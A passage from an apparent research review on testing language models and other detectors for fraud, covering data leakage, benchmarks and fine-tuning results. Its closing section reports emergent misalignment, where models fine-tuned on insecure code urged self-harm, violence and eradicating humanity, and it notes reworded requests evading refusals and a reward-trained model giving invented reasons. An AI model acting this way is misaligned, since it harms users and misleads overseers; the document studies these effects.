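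Changes to the content can matter at least as much as changes to the policy. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their rules for refusing harmful requests, then tested whether they followed them. Llama 3.3's stated rule was to always refuse in 36 of 45 categories of harm, but on average its behaviour matched its stated rules only about a quarter of the time. Rewording the harmful requests lowered refusal rates by 19 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4.1, for example, refused 67% of the original requests and 23% of the reworded ones. Labelling messages under a supplied policy is a different task from refusing requests, and models may do it more consistently because they are given the rule.

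## Training on some kinds of fraud and testing on others

A bank or shopping site with thousands of labelled frauds can fine-tune a model on them instead of relying on a prompt or a written policy. Fine-tuned models tend to do very well on fraud that resembles their training examples, but the next fraud may be different. To find out how well a model would detect it, researchers have to leave some fraud out of training and test the model on it. The score depends heavily on which fraud they leave out.

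### Near-copies on both sides of a random split

The usual method is a random split, in which the researcher shuffles all the labelled messages, trains the model on perhaps 80% of them and tests it on the other 20%. Fraudsters who send bulk texts often change only the amount, the link or the name of the courier, so near-copies of the same message can end up in both sets. The model can then score well on those messages by memorising its training data.

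Suppose a bank's collection contains three versions of one parcel text, and one of them lands in the test set. Each of the other two also has a 20% chance of landing there, so the chance that the model trained on neither is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). With ten versions, it is about one in two million. A program that only looked for close matches to known frauds would therefore catch nearly every such test message, but it would catch none of them if the bank put all versions of a text in either the training set or the test set.

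Researchers sometimes create near-copies themselves. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) expanded 5,000 messages into 20,000 training messages by adding altered versions. Randomly splitting the 20,000 would have put versions of many messages in both the training and test sets, but they tested their model on a separate collection.

Company data also contains near-copies, though they are harder to spot. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) studies restatements, where a company corrects accounts it has already published, for honest or dishonest reasons. Transcripts of managers' calls with investors predicted restatements better than chance, but the prediction weakened when the researchers removed cases related to special-purpose acquisition companies, which raise money from investors to buy another business. Many of these cases came from 2021, around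 the time of a regulator's statement on how to account for warrants, a type of share option. A model that has learned to recognise one wave of similar corrections may be poor at recognising the next.

It is hard to guess how much a random split inflates a score, so readers can't discount every random-split result by a standard amount. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) compares random splits with splits by date for several kinds of financial headline, none of them about fraud. For clinical trial news, the random split gave a score 4.2 times as high as the split by date, and performance on a final set of later headlines was close to zero. For mergers and acquisitions, the random split gave a slightly lower score, apparently because the useful words stayed the same over time.

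### What each stricter split tests

A simple remedy is to split the data by a unit larger than a single message. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives guidance for systems that read invoices and bank statements, and most of it also applies to fraud. The paper recommends splitting by the largest practical unit that keeps related examples together, such as a customer, a supplier, a family of templates or a period of time. It also recommends at least three test sets: one with familiar templates, one with new templates or institutions, and one from a later date or different recording conditions.

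The choice of unit determines which degree of novelty the test measures.

| Kept out of training | Example | Novelty tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | One text in five | Often almost none |
| All versions of some texts | Every copy of one parcel text | New wording |
| Some companies or accounts | Every report by one firm | New people, mostly using known schemes |
| Everything after a date | All messages from 2024 | Whatever has changed since |
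| One scheme | Tax-office texts, with other impersonation kept in training | A new scheme in a known category |
| One category | All fake investments | A new category |

Splitting the training and test data by company matters most for financial reports. *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?* (Amin and Aßenmacher, 2025) presents a collection built from the sections of American annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. Companies reuse much of this text from year to year, and an accounting fraud can last for several years. If a model trains on a company's fraudulent reports for 2019 and 2021, it can classify the 2020 report correctly just by recognising the company.

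Language models make this harder to prevent. The study of earnings calls found that masking the text did not hide a company's identity from a language model. The model's pre-training data may also have included coverage of a well-known scandal, even if the company is kept out of the fine-tuning data.

A split by account can leave a smaller gap between the training and test data. *TSAI-MetaFraud* (2026), a benchmark of payments in virtual worlds, assigns 80% of the users to training and the rest to testing. Each of its 8,593 test payments involves at least one new user, but the other party may be someone whose past payments the model has already seen, so the model could partly rely on that person's record.

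Splitting transactions by date comes closest to real use, because a working detector learns from the past and has to judge the present. How well this tests a detector on new kinds of fraud depends on how much fraud changed between the training and test periods. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a detector tested on three sets of transactions, all split by date. The main set simulates 42 fraud rings using three known types of scheme, and another simulates only a single month of mobile payments. Unless the simulated fraudsters changed their methods partway through, the later frauds in these two sets were the same kinds as the earlier ones.

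Labels can also leak later information into training. Investigators may take years to uncover an accounting fraud, so a company's 2020 report might not be labeled "fraudulent" until 2023. A model meant to reflect what a bank could have known at the end of 2020 should not train on that label.

No split between training and test data removes a false clue that runs through the whole collection. *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026) reports such a clue in the first version of its payroll simulator. Models could exploit it, but it would not predict fraud in a real company. Testing on different simulated companies would probably not have exposed it, since the same program produced them all. The remedy was to pair frauds with honest "twins" that differ as little as possible. For text messages, a genuine request for import VAT could be the twin of a fraudulent request for a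 parcel fee.

### Leaving out a whole category

Few experiments leave a whole category of fraud out of training. *LOKI* (Paudel and Stringhini, 2025) reports one of the most careful. LOKI predicts which search queries will lead to fraudulent websites, so that investigators know where to look. It does not classify messages or websites.

Paudel and Stringhini define a query's "toxicity" as the share of its results that are scams. In their example, "Double my bitcoin quickly" returned 6 scam sites out of 20, a toxicity of 0.3, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returned 2 out of 20, or 0.1. A separate classifier labeled sites as scams or not using 103 features, such as the age of the web address and the number of links on the page. In tests on known sites, it had a precision of 98% and a recall of about 97%.

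LOKI's own model is DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT, and its training has two stages:

1. A "teacher" model learns to predict toxicity from a query together with descriptions of the scam sites that the query returned.
2. A "student" model learns to predict toxicity from the query alone. The training procedure rewards it for matching the true scores and for imitating the teacher's predictions and internal representations.

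Only the student is practical to use on a large scale, because the teacher needs the search results that investigators are trying to avoid paying for.

The researchers ran the experiment five times, each time training on four categories and testing on the fifth. The table shows the average toxicity of the queries each method selected from the category left out. "Best possible" is the average for the 20 most toxic queries.

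| Category left out | Best simple method | DistilBERT without a teacher | LOKI's student | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Cryptocurrency and money | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Dating and gambling | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Medicine and pharmacies | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Pets and animals | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The student reached 87% of the best possible score for cryptocurrency and 86% for dating and gambling. These are good results for a small model that, in each run, had not trained on any queries from the test category. The simple methods had an advantage in some categories because they selected queries containing words already associated with scams in that category.

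Shopping was the exception. The student scored only 63% of the best possible and may have done no better than random selection. Paudel and Stringhini studied only queries with low or medium advertiser competition, and in shopping both groups had an average toxicity of about 0.12, the same as the queries the student selected. But the student found 50 scam sites per query, compared with 41 for the best simple method. These figures are hard to reconcile with equal toxicity, so the student's 0.12 may be an underestimate.

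Paudel and Stringhini note that the student tested on shopping also fell well short of its teacher, which scored 0.15. They explain that imitating a teacher works less well on data unlike the training data. But the test category was new in all five runs, and for cryptocurrency the student slightly outscored its teacher, so something about shopping in particular must matter too.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers found the words most associated with toxic queries in each category and used them to pick queries in that category and the others. For pharmacies, the category's own words selected queries with an average toxicity of 0.23, while with words from dating and gambling the average was only 0.14. For shopping, the average was just 0.08 or 0.09 with words from any category, including shopping's own. Those included "cheap", "free" and "sale", which honest shops use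 all the time. Training on other categories may therefore work poorly for shopping mainly because it is hard to tell from a shopping query who will answer it. Training on shopping queries might not have helped much either.

LOKI also groups scams by line of business rather than by method of deception. A fake pet breeder and a fake shoe shop both take money for something that never arrives, so leaving out pets mostly tests a new scheme that uses a known method. Cryptocurrency scams often promise profits instead of goods, so the run that leaves them out comes nearest to testing a new method. The student came closest to the best possible score on that run, which is encouraging.

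However, the researchers chose the best version of the teacher using a tenth of the data from whichever of the five categories they had left out. Someone facing a truly new kind of fraud would have no such data.

They then used LOKI to select 980 queries across 49 narrower categories. These led to 271,161 websites, and the classifier labelled 52,493 of them as scams. Nobody checked them all by hand. ScamAdviser gave about 38% of the labelled sites a score of 85 or more, which earlier researchers had treated as the score of an honest site. Some of these are probably false alarms, although rating services can also be slow to notice new frauds. The 49 categories all came from the researchers' original collection of scam sites, so the search looked for new sites within known categories.

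The model in LOKI has far less background knowledge than a large language model, so its results could underestimate what fine-tuned models can do. PolicyMem did only slightly worse without a whole list of policies, which also suggests that models can handle missing categories, at least for harmful content in general. But finding queries that lead to scams is easier in one respect than detecting the scams themselves, because the model doesn't have to tell a fraudulent site from an honest one beside it.

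### Fake shops from two years later

Testing a trained detector on later data shows how quickly it can go out of date. In *SCAMNET* (2025), Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recognise fraudulent online shops, which offer large discounts and then send counterfeits or nothing. The training data included 18,922 honest and fraudulent websites collected between December 2018 and November 2021. For each site, the model received the web address, the main page's text, the outgoing links and the registration details.

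The researchers compared ScamNet with BEYOND PHISH, an earlier neural network that uses hand-picked features, and with language models that had no such training. One test set came from the same period as the training data. The other contained 340 fraudulent and 1,923 legitimate sites the team found in May and June 2024 by searching for shopping terms.

| Detector | Recall, older sites | False positive rate, older sites | Recall, 2024 sites | False positive rate, 2024 sites |
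|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 91.3% | 11.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4, two examples | 68.9% | 1.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 89.4% | 38.5% | 84.6% | 26.1% |
| BEYOND PHISH | 90.1% | 3.7% | 22.4% | 7.5% |
| ScamNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 95.6% | 0.6% |

On the older sites, the untuned language models did worse overall than BEYOND PHISH. GPT-4 without examples caught about as many fraudulent shops but wrongly flagged three times as many honest ones. Given one honest and one fraudulent site as examples, it wrongly flagged far fewer honest shops but missed nearly a third of the fraudulent ones. The size principle predicts that a single fraudulent example will narrow what a model counts as fraud, though the honest example could also have made GPT-4 more cautious. Given the same examples, GPT-3.5 instead flagged almost every site.

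BEYOND PHISH did much worse on the 2024 sites, catching only about 76 of the 340 frauds. It depends heavily on features of the web address, which fraudsters can easily change. The untuned Llama model caught almost as large a share of the frauds as before. It had not been trained to recognize fake shops from 2020, so it didn't rely on outdated features. The team collected the new sites in its own way, which may also explain part of the drop for BEYOND PHISH.

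The paper's abstract reports that detection improved from 22.35% with BEYOND PHISH to 95.59% with ScamNet. That difference is not the effect of fine-tuning a language model, which raised Llama's recall on the new sites by much less, from 84.55% to 95.59%. Fine-tuning also cut false positives from about 500 of the 1,923 honest shops to 11, which matters more than the gain in recall.

Most of this improvement seems to have come from 200 training examples that included written reasons for each label. Fine-tuning on the 18,922 labelled sites raised F1 on the 2024 sites from 0.51 to 0.65 at best. Bitaab and colleagues then trained the model on the 200 additional examples, and F1 rose to 0.96. GPT-4 drafted most of the reasons, and people checked and corrected them.

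Perhaps the model learned from the reasons which signs of fraud would still matter on newer sites. This would fit Lampinen and Chaudhry's finding that models generalise better when their training data includes inferences as well as the original text. But the team did not train a version on the same 200 sites with labels alone, so the second round may have helped in some other way, for instance by correcting a tendency to flag too many sites. They also seem to have used results on the 2024 sites to choose some training settings, which would make the final scores slightly too high.

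It is less clear that the gain would carry over to new kinds of shop. The 2024 sites came from many different campaigns, and a plot of the two test sets showed little overlap between them, so the test included wording and designs that were new to ScamNet. But the team did not leave any kind of shop out of training or report results by type of goods. A fake seller of concert tickets, or a shop that hides an expensive subscription behind a free sample, would be a better test. Memorisation probably explains little of the result, because fake shops rarely last long and Meta released Llama 3 before the team began collecting the 2024 sites.

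### Outside datasets and romance scams

Researchers often test a trained model on somebody else's dataset to see whether it generalises, but this is useful only if that dataset contains fraud. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their 20,000 messages and reported accuracies of 0.88 and 0.82 on two outside collections. They describe these as general scam datasets, but their reference list shows that both are collections of spam.

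Much spam is unwanted but honest advertising, so a good fraud detector should often leave messages labeled as spam unflagged. About 87% of the messages in the collection on which the model scored 0.88 are ordinary texts, so a program that never flagged anything would score 0.87. Some of the training messages came from other public spam collections, so the new data was not very different from the training data. The fine-tuned BERT that lost its advantage on a security company's messages had a harder test.

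Chang and colleagues' results by type of scam are more useful. Their full system first runs four simple classifiers and uses the fine-tuned Llama model only if they disagree. It caught 98% of loan scams, 97% of finance scams and 97% of pet scams, but 84% of recruitment scams, 77% of lottery scams and 73% of romance scams. Deliberate rewording also lowers detection.

The researchers think romance scams are harder because they depend on emotional manipulation and contain fewer clear references to money. A fake pet seller usually mentions a shipping charge or an adoption fee, and a fake lender offers unusual terms. A message like "I think about you every morning" could come from a scammer or a real partner.

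Lottery scams complicate this explanation, because they mention money constantly but were almost as hard to catch. The missing sign may instead be a request for payment. Romance and lottery scammers often begin by offering love or a prize, and ask for money only after the victim replies. If the missing request is the reason, the opening message contains too little evidence, as with the wrong-number scams in Lu and Butler's data, and a detector would do better to follow the whole conversation.

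The romance result may also rest on very few messages, since a detector that caught 19 out of 26 would have a recall of 0.7308. Chang and colleagues did not deliberately exclude any type of scam from the training data, and the detector might have done poorly on romance scams simply because that data contained few of them.

A better experiment would test three versions of the same large model on romance scams: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on every type of fraud except romance scams, and one fine-tuned on all types. Suppose they caught 60%, 75% and 90%, with equal false positive rates. The first 60% would come from what the model knew before fine-tuning, the next 15 points from what it learned from other kinds of fraud, and the last 15 from the romance examples. If the second version caught only 50%, fine-tuning on other frauds would have made the model worse at recognising romance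 scams. LOKI leaves out categories but uses a small model, while ScamNet and Scam Shield use larger models but don't leave out any categories.

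## Tests on payments and company accounts

Most of the frauds in the earlier tests relied on text written to deceive people. But when a thief pays with a stolen card, the bank receives only numbers and codes. Company accounts contain both figures and managers' explanations of them.

### A card payment beside a scam text

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) reproduces the record of a fraudulent card payment from IEEE-CIS, a public collection of real transactions. The table shows this record next to the parcel-fee text.

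| | Parcel-fee text | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £1.99, described as a "release fee" | 12.205, with no reason given |
| Identity | Someone posing as a courier | card1: 2801; card2: 130; an email address at gmail.com |
| Request | Pay through this link | None |
| Time | Now, while "we are holding your parcel" | 10372086, probably seconds since an undisclosed date |
| Place | A copy of a delivery company's website | addr1: missing |
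| Anything else | Nothing | card6: credit; C1: 3; C13: 0; C14: 0 |

Anyone who knows how people cheat one another can see what each part of the text is for, but the payment record has no such parts. Honest customers also spend $12, use Gmail and leave address fields empty, and the data's publishers disguised many column names, so an outsider can't tell what C1 counts. Even with clear names, the best evidence of fraud would often be in other records, which might show that the same card had been used for five purchases in the past hour. A model's training text probably contains thousands of descriptions of parcel scams and very few card payments marked as fraudulent.

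Tan and colleagues list further difficulties. A real payment can have hundreds of fields, most of them irrelevant, and fewer than 1% of payments may be fraudulent. Institutions also define fraud differently, and a bare prompt doesn't include the local definition.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B incorrectly rated the risk of this payment as 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. It relied on sensible background knowledge: the amount was low, Gmail is a reputable provider and the card was an ordinary credit card.

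### Prompted models and trained ones

*FinFraudBench* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese language model from 2024, with detectors trained on payments. The language model was prompted with one transaction at a time, with either no labelled examples or four. Half the payments in each test set were fraudulent.

| Detector | Card recall | Card precision | Transfer recall | Transfer precision |
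|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, no examples | 12.6% | 84.1% | 3.6% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, four examples | 37.4% | 98.4% | 8.6% | 95.6% |
| MLP | 51.7% | 98.2% | 34.6% | 99.3% |
| GCN | 8.4% | 98.6% | 46.4% | 97.3% |
| SeHGNN | 51.7% | 99.6% | 76.8% | Over 99.9% |
| HGT | 66.9% | 99.1% | 55.9% | 99.9% |

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network that classifies each payment using only its own fields. The other three trained detectors are graph networks, which also use links between payments that share a customer, card, merchant or location. SeHGNN and HGT distinguish between these kinds of link, but GCN does not.

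The MLP is the fairest comparison because it had no more information about each payment than the language model did. It was trained on about 37,000 labelled card payments, only 214 of them fraudulent, but caught four times as many frauds as Qwen2-7B did when given no examples. For this task, training on a couple of hundred relevant cases was more useful than the language model's training on general text.

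Giving Qwen2-7B four examples nearly tripled its recall on card payments. The examples helped much less reliably on bank transfers, where recall averaged 8.6% across the five test sets, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

Despite its low recall, Qwen2-7B could often distinguish fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones. Its AUROC on transfers without examples was 0.81, so in about four out of five pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate transfer, it gave the fraudulent one the higher risk score. But it rarely scored a payment highly enough to flag it. On card payments, its AUROC was only 0.66, compared with 0.82 for GCN, so GCN ranked card payments better even though GCN caught fewer frauds.

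The high precision figures also depend on the balanced test sets. Qwen2-7B, given no examples, wrongly flagged about 2.4% of honest card payments. In the full dataset, only 0.52% of card payments are fraudulent. At that rate, Qwen2-7B's precision would fall from 84% to about 3%, and HGT's from 99% to roughly 37%.

### Looking up similar payments

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose gives the model a small set of relevant cases for each payment. It works in four steps:

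1. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learns from past payments which fields best predict fraud. The system keeps the top ten.
2. For each new payment, the system looks for past payments with the same values in fields such as card type. If nothing matches on all of them, it drops the less important ones.
3. Among the matches, it picks the 20 payments with the most similar numbers. It first rescales each number x to z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, where μ is the field's average and σ its standard deviation, so that fields with large values don't dominate.
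4. It writes these payments out as sentences, each marked as fraud or not, and asks the model to rate the new payment from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as fraud.

With this help, GPT-OSS-20B raised its rating of the $12 payment from 2 to 4. Its explanation was that most of the examples with a Gmail address, a credit card and a C1 value of at least 2 were fraudulent. The model could use C1 without a definition of it.

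The researchers tested six open models on four public datasets. They used 8,000 payments from each dataset and kept the original ratio of fraudulent to honest payments. The table shows F1 for two of the models and for two methods designed for tabular data: XGBoost, which builds decision trees, and TabM, a recent neural network.

| Detector | CCF | CCFRAUD | IEEE-CIS | PAYSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
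| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with similar payments | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompt only | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B with similar payments | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

On IEEE-CIS, which has the richest set of fields, the remedy closed about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and TabM. This isn't evidence that the model had started to extend what it had learned about fraud. Gemma 3 often predicted whichever label was more common among the 20 examples.

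The PAYSIM test set contains only 13 frauds, so its scores are very uncertain, but every model given similar payments caught the same 11. For those 11, all the retrieved payments were frauds. For the two that every model missed, all the retrieved payments were legitimate. The models were generalising by resemblance, which would probably fail on a new scheme because the payments most like a new fraud may well all be legitimate. The comparison doesn't include a vote among the labels of the 20 retrieved payments without a language model, which would have been a useful check.

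Fine-tuning on past payments did not clearly improve results. On IEEE-CIS, three fine-tuned models caught between 28% and 41% of frauds. With retrieved examples, the same models caught between 59% and 68%, but with lower precision. On CCFRAUD, a simulated dataset, two of the three did better after fine-tuning.

### Training by reward on online orders

Disguised column names could explain some of these failures, and Tan and colleagues expect real column names to help. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data closer to ordinary language in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*. A Chinese payment company supplied records of online orders, including customers' names, products, delivery addresses and earlier orders. The records also show whether the buyer used a VPN, which hides an internet user's location, and how far the buyer's connection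 was from the delivery address.

The test set had 5,000 orders, 9.6% of them fraudulent. A detector that flagged orders at random would flag the same share of fraudulent orders as of honest ones, and the large models came very close to doing this.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 0.149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 29.7% | 9.9% | 0.150 |
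| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.7% | 47.1% | 9.7% | 0.162 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 84.4% | 79.4% | 10.2% | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 43.1% | 10.6% | 30.8% | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 42.5% | 10.0% | 31.2% | 0.360 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 46.0% | 12.7% | 27.8% | 0.347 |

Only two of the eleven untrained models scored above 0.175, the F1 that flagging every order would have given, so readable fields alone were not enough to detect fraud well. As Lin and colleagues observe, the models could often identify a distant address or a hidden location, but they had no information on how often this company's honest customers had the same features in their orders. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning because a shop has to approve orders quickly, and longer reasoning might have improved the results.

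They then trained three small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Experts did not have to write out model explanations. The model wrote several analyses of each order, listing signs of risk and of trust before giving a verdict. It earned a large reward if the verdict matched the bank's label and a smaller one for using the right format. The procedure compared each reward r with the others for the same order:

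advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four analyses of an order and only one reaches the right verdict. If that one scores 3.5 and the others score 1 each, the average is 1.625 and the standard deviation is about 1.08. The correct analysis then has an advantage of about +1.73, and the others have about −0.58 each. Training makes reasoning like that in the correct analysis more likely and reasoning like that in the others less likely. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero, so the model learns most from orders it sometimes gets wrong.

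Training roughly doubled each model's F1, mainly by reducing false alarms. The 8B model flagged 79% of honest orders before training and 10% after. It also caught fewer frauds, but it was now over four times as likely to flag a fraudulent order as an honest one, so it had probably learned to tell them apart, not just to flag fewer orders.

In a second version, the prompt listed warning signs from the company's fraud experts and required a short answer. F1 after training reached only 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers think the list discouraged the models from looking for other signs. But the short answers also left less room for reasoning. No version tested either change alone, so the list may not have hurt performance.

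Lin and colleagues argue that their method can discover new signs of fraud. They trained their models on orders from the second half of 2023 and tested them on orders from the first half of 2024, so the models did work on later orders. But the researchers did not check whether the later frauds used new schemes. They also reported no baseline such as XGBoost, which is a serious omission given how well such methods did in the other studies.

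The models' written reasons need to be checked separately from their verdicts. After training, the share of the 14B model's answers that another model judged free of factual errors fell by 46.7 percentage points, while the two smaller models stayed above 80%. The researchers suggest that the 14B model learned to be persuasive to earn rewards. However, the reward depended only on the verdict and the format, so persuasive reasons would not have increased it. A simpler explanation is that the reward did not penalize invented reasons.

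### Misleading company reports

Accounting fraud gives a language model more text to work with. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collects cases against 84 companies from the enforcement records of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and matches them with the companies' reports. It tests eight model versions on three tasks, none of which involves training.

In the first test, the model received a company's original figures, its corrected figures and the managers' explanation for its results, then judged whether the explanation was right. Every model scored at least 97%, but the explanation was wrong in all 34 cases, so a program that always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. The models were much worse at identifying the true cause. For example, MQ Associates reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002 and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million, because it had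 underestimated how much of its customers' bills it would never collect. GPT-5.5 rejected the managers' explanation only because that explanation concerned growth in earlier years.

The second task gave each model a single passage from a report and asked whether it was misleading. The benchmark labels all 294 passages as misleading, so this task can't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 answered yes for about 12 passages, or 4.1%. The best score was 24.5%, from a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering.

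In some cases, "not misleading" was a reasonable answer, despite the low scores. One passage, from the Tribune Company, reported that revenue had risen by 2% thanks to several parts of the business. The company had inflated its newspaper circulation figures, which the passage didn't mention. A model can't use background knowledge to detect an omission unless something in the text suggests that a fact is missing. In earlier tests, models often flagged honest messages as scams. Here they did almost the reverse, perhaps because a misleading annual report is written in the same sober style as an honest one.

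GPT-5.5 also seems to have treated frankness as a sign of honesty. It cleared a passage from MQ Associates partly because the company admitted growing more slowly than its market. A fraudster could easily exploit this by admitting a minor problem.

The third task is the most relevant to how models extend rules, because it tests whether they can recognise a known pattern in a new case. The model received a description of the misconduct and definitions of five patterns, and had to choose the main pattern.

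| Pattern | Meaning | Cases | GPT-5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue timing | Recording sales too early, or inventing them | 110 | 58.4% |
| Accounting estimate | Manipulating judgments such as expected bad debts | 107 | 51.9% |
| Expense deferral | Delaying or hiding costs | 37 | 45.2% |
| Narrative distortion | Misleading descriptions or omissions | 23 | 34.8% |
| Earnings smoothing | Moving income between periods to look steady | 18 | 50.0% |

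GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 52.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-flash had the lowest, 42.0%. Always choosing "revenue timing" would have scored 37.3%. DeepSeek-V4-flash was heavily biased towards that answer and gave it for every case of narrative distortion.

Both models put the Tribune case under revenue timing. According to the case description, two newspapers had inflated their circulation through "fictitious sales", a phrase that also appeared in the definition of revenue timing. Liu and colleagues say the models matched the words and did not account for the fact that circulation measures readership and is not an entry in the accounts. That is plausible, but the definition included fictitious sales without qualification, so a careful person might have made the same choice. Many frauds also fit more than one pattern, and annotators had to pick the dominant one.

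The task measures how well a model sorts frauds by method. The description already sets out the misconduct, so choosing the wrong pattern is not the same as missing a fraud. A model that sorts frauds badly could still recognise that a new scheme is dishonest, but it would be unreliable for deciding which rule should cover the scheme.

The pre-training data may also have included coverage of these scandals, and a split by company like Amin and Aßenmacher's would not prevent that. The scores may therefore be higher than they would be for a fraud that had not yet come to light.

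### A checklist and 43 clean statements

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a company's financial statements contained an error. It gave them a checklist of accounting relationships, such as that the parts of a total should add up to it. The main test used 43 clean sets of statements from large American companies and 62 in which a program had changed one number by at least 0.5% and, in most cases, no more than 20%.

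Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven of them, including those with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, flagged none of the clean statements and found all 62 errors.

When the models raised false alarms, their arithmetic was usually correct. The statements were abridged, so the listed items often did not add up to the total. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and compared this with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the statement left out. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were about real but harmless differences like this.

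Panda found the same problem in a program that used no language model. With 15 checks that always hold in the clean statements, the program raised no false alarms and caught 53% of the errors in the full collection. With 30 checks, including some that hold only if no items are missing, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. Most of these language models seem to have applied the checks much as the program did, although in principle they should do better because they can assess whether a check applies.

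The evidence that the checklist caused the false alarms is incomplete. Only one model, MiniMax M2.5, also ran without the checklist, and it still flagged every clean statement. The request to look for errors may have been enough to cause these false alarms. Panda wrote another prompt warning models not to treat the visible items as complete, but did not report results for it.

If the checklist did contribute, it had the opposite effect to the list of twelve scam signs, which made several weaker models less likely to flag honest messages. This may be because most honest messages contain few signs of a scam, whereas an honest but abridged set of accounts fails many checks. Rule writers can find such problems in advance by testing each rule on known honest cases. If many of those cases break a rule, it needs a condition, such as "compare the parts with the total only if the statement lists every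 part".

The small number of clean statements matters most for the best result. A detector that flags none of the 43 could still have an actual false positive rate as high as 8.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A detector that flags all 43 clearly performs badly, even on a sample this small. Claude Sonnet 4's perfect recall was also partly an artefact, because some altered figures had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded those figures, the model's recall fell to 79%.

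The 62 errors were random changes to single numbers, not frauds. Someone who falsifies accounts usually adjusts several figures so that they still agree. Those accounts would pass a checklist of sums, however well the model applied it.

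## Retraining models on narrow examples of deceit

The tests with fake jobs and free furniture suggested that a model can recognise a fraud and still take part in it. Other experiments test how a model's own conduct generalises, rather than its judgement of other people's conduct. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, then ask it questions on other subjects. The model often behaves badly on those subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

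### Insecure code and the security course

Jan Betley and colleagues found the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and arguing for eradicating humanity.

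Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found bad answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same questions.

In a control, Betley's team kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. So the code alone can't have caused the misconduct. Giving unsafe code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but giving it in response to an ordinary request is careless or malicious. The model seems to have learned something from what its training answers implied about the person giving them.

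*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports two findings that complicate this result. Models trained on the teaching version still write insecure code about as often as the others, and they also misbehave on unrelated questions a small fraction of the time when the prompt includes the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The paper suggests that a training prompt which accounts for the bad behaviour "inoculates" the model, making it less likely to learn to behave that way everywhere. On this view, the teaching context partly confined the misconduct to prompts that mention teaching, rather than fully preventing it.

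Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model from 2024, and the teaching context did not reduce bad answers. Models trained on insecure code gave bad answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Implied intent did affect the first adjustment of the weights, which pushed the model towards bad answers slightly harder when the code had no teaching context. But that difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. The evidence for implied intent therefore comes mainly from the original experiment with a larger model.

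### Training data closer to fraud

Insecure code has little in common with a parcel scam. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues published a closer example, a set of 6,000 answers giving risky financial advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a set of the same size and describes such answers as recommending that people invest an emergency fund in volatile assets, borrow to speculate, or concentrate their savings in a high-risk opportunity. This advice is harmful, but it isn't quite fraud, because the adviser gains nothing and the advice need not contain a false statement.

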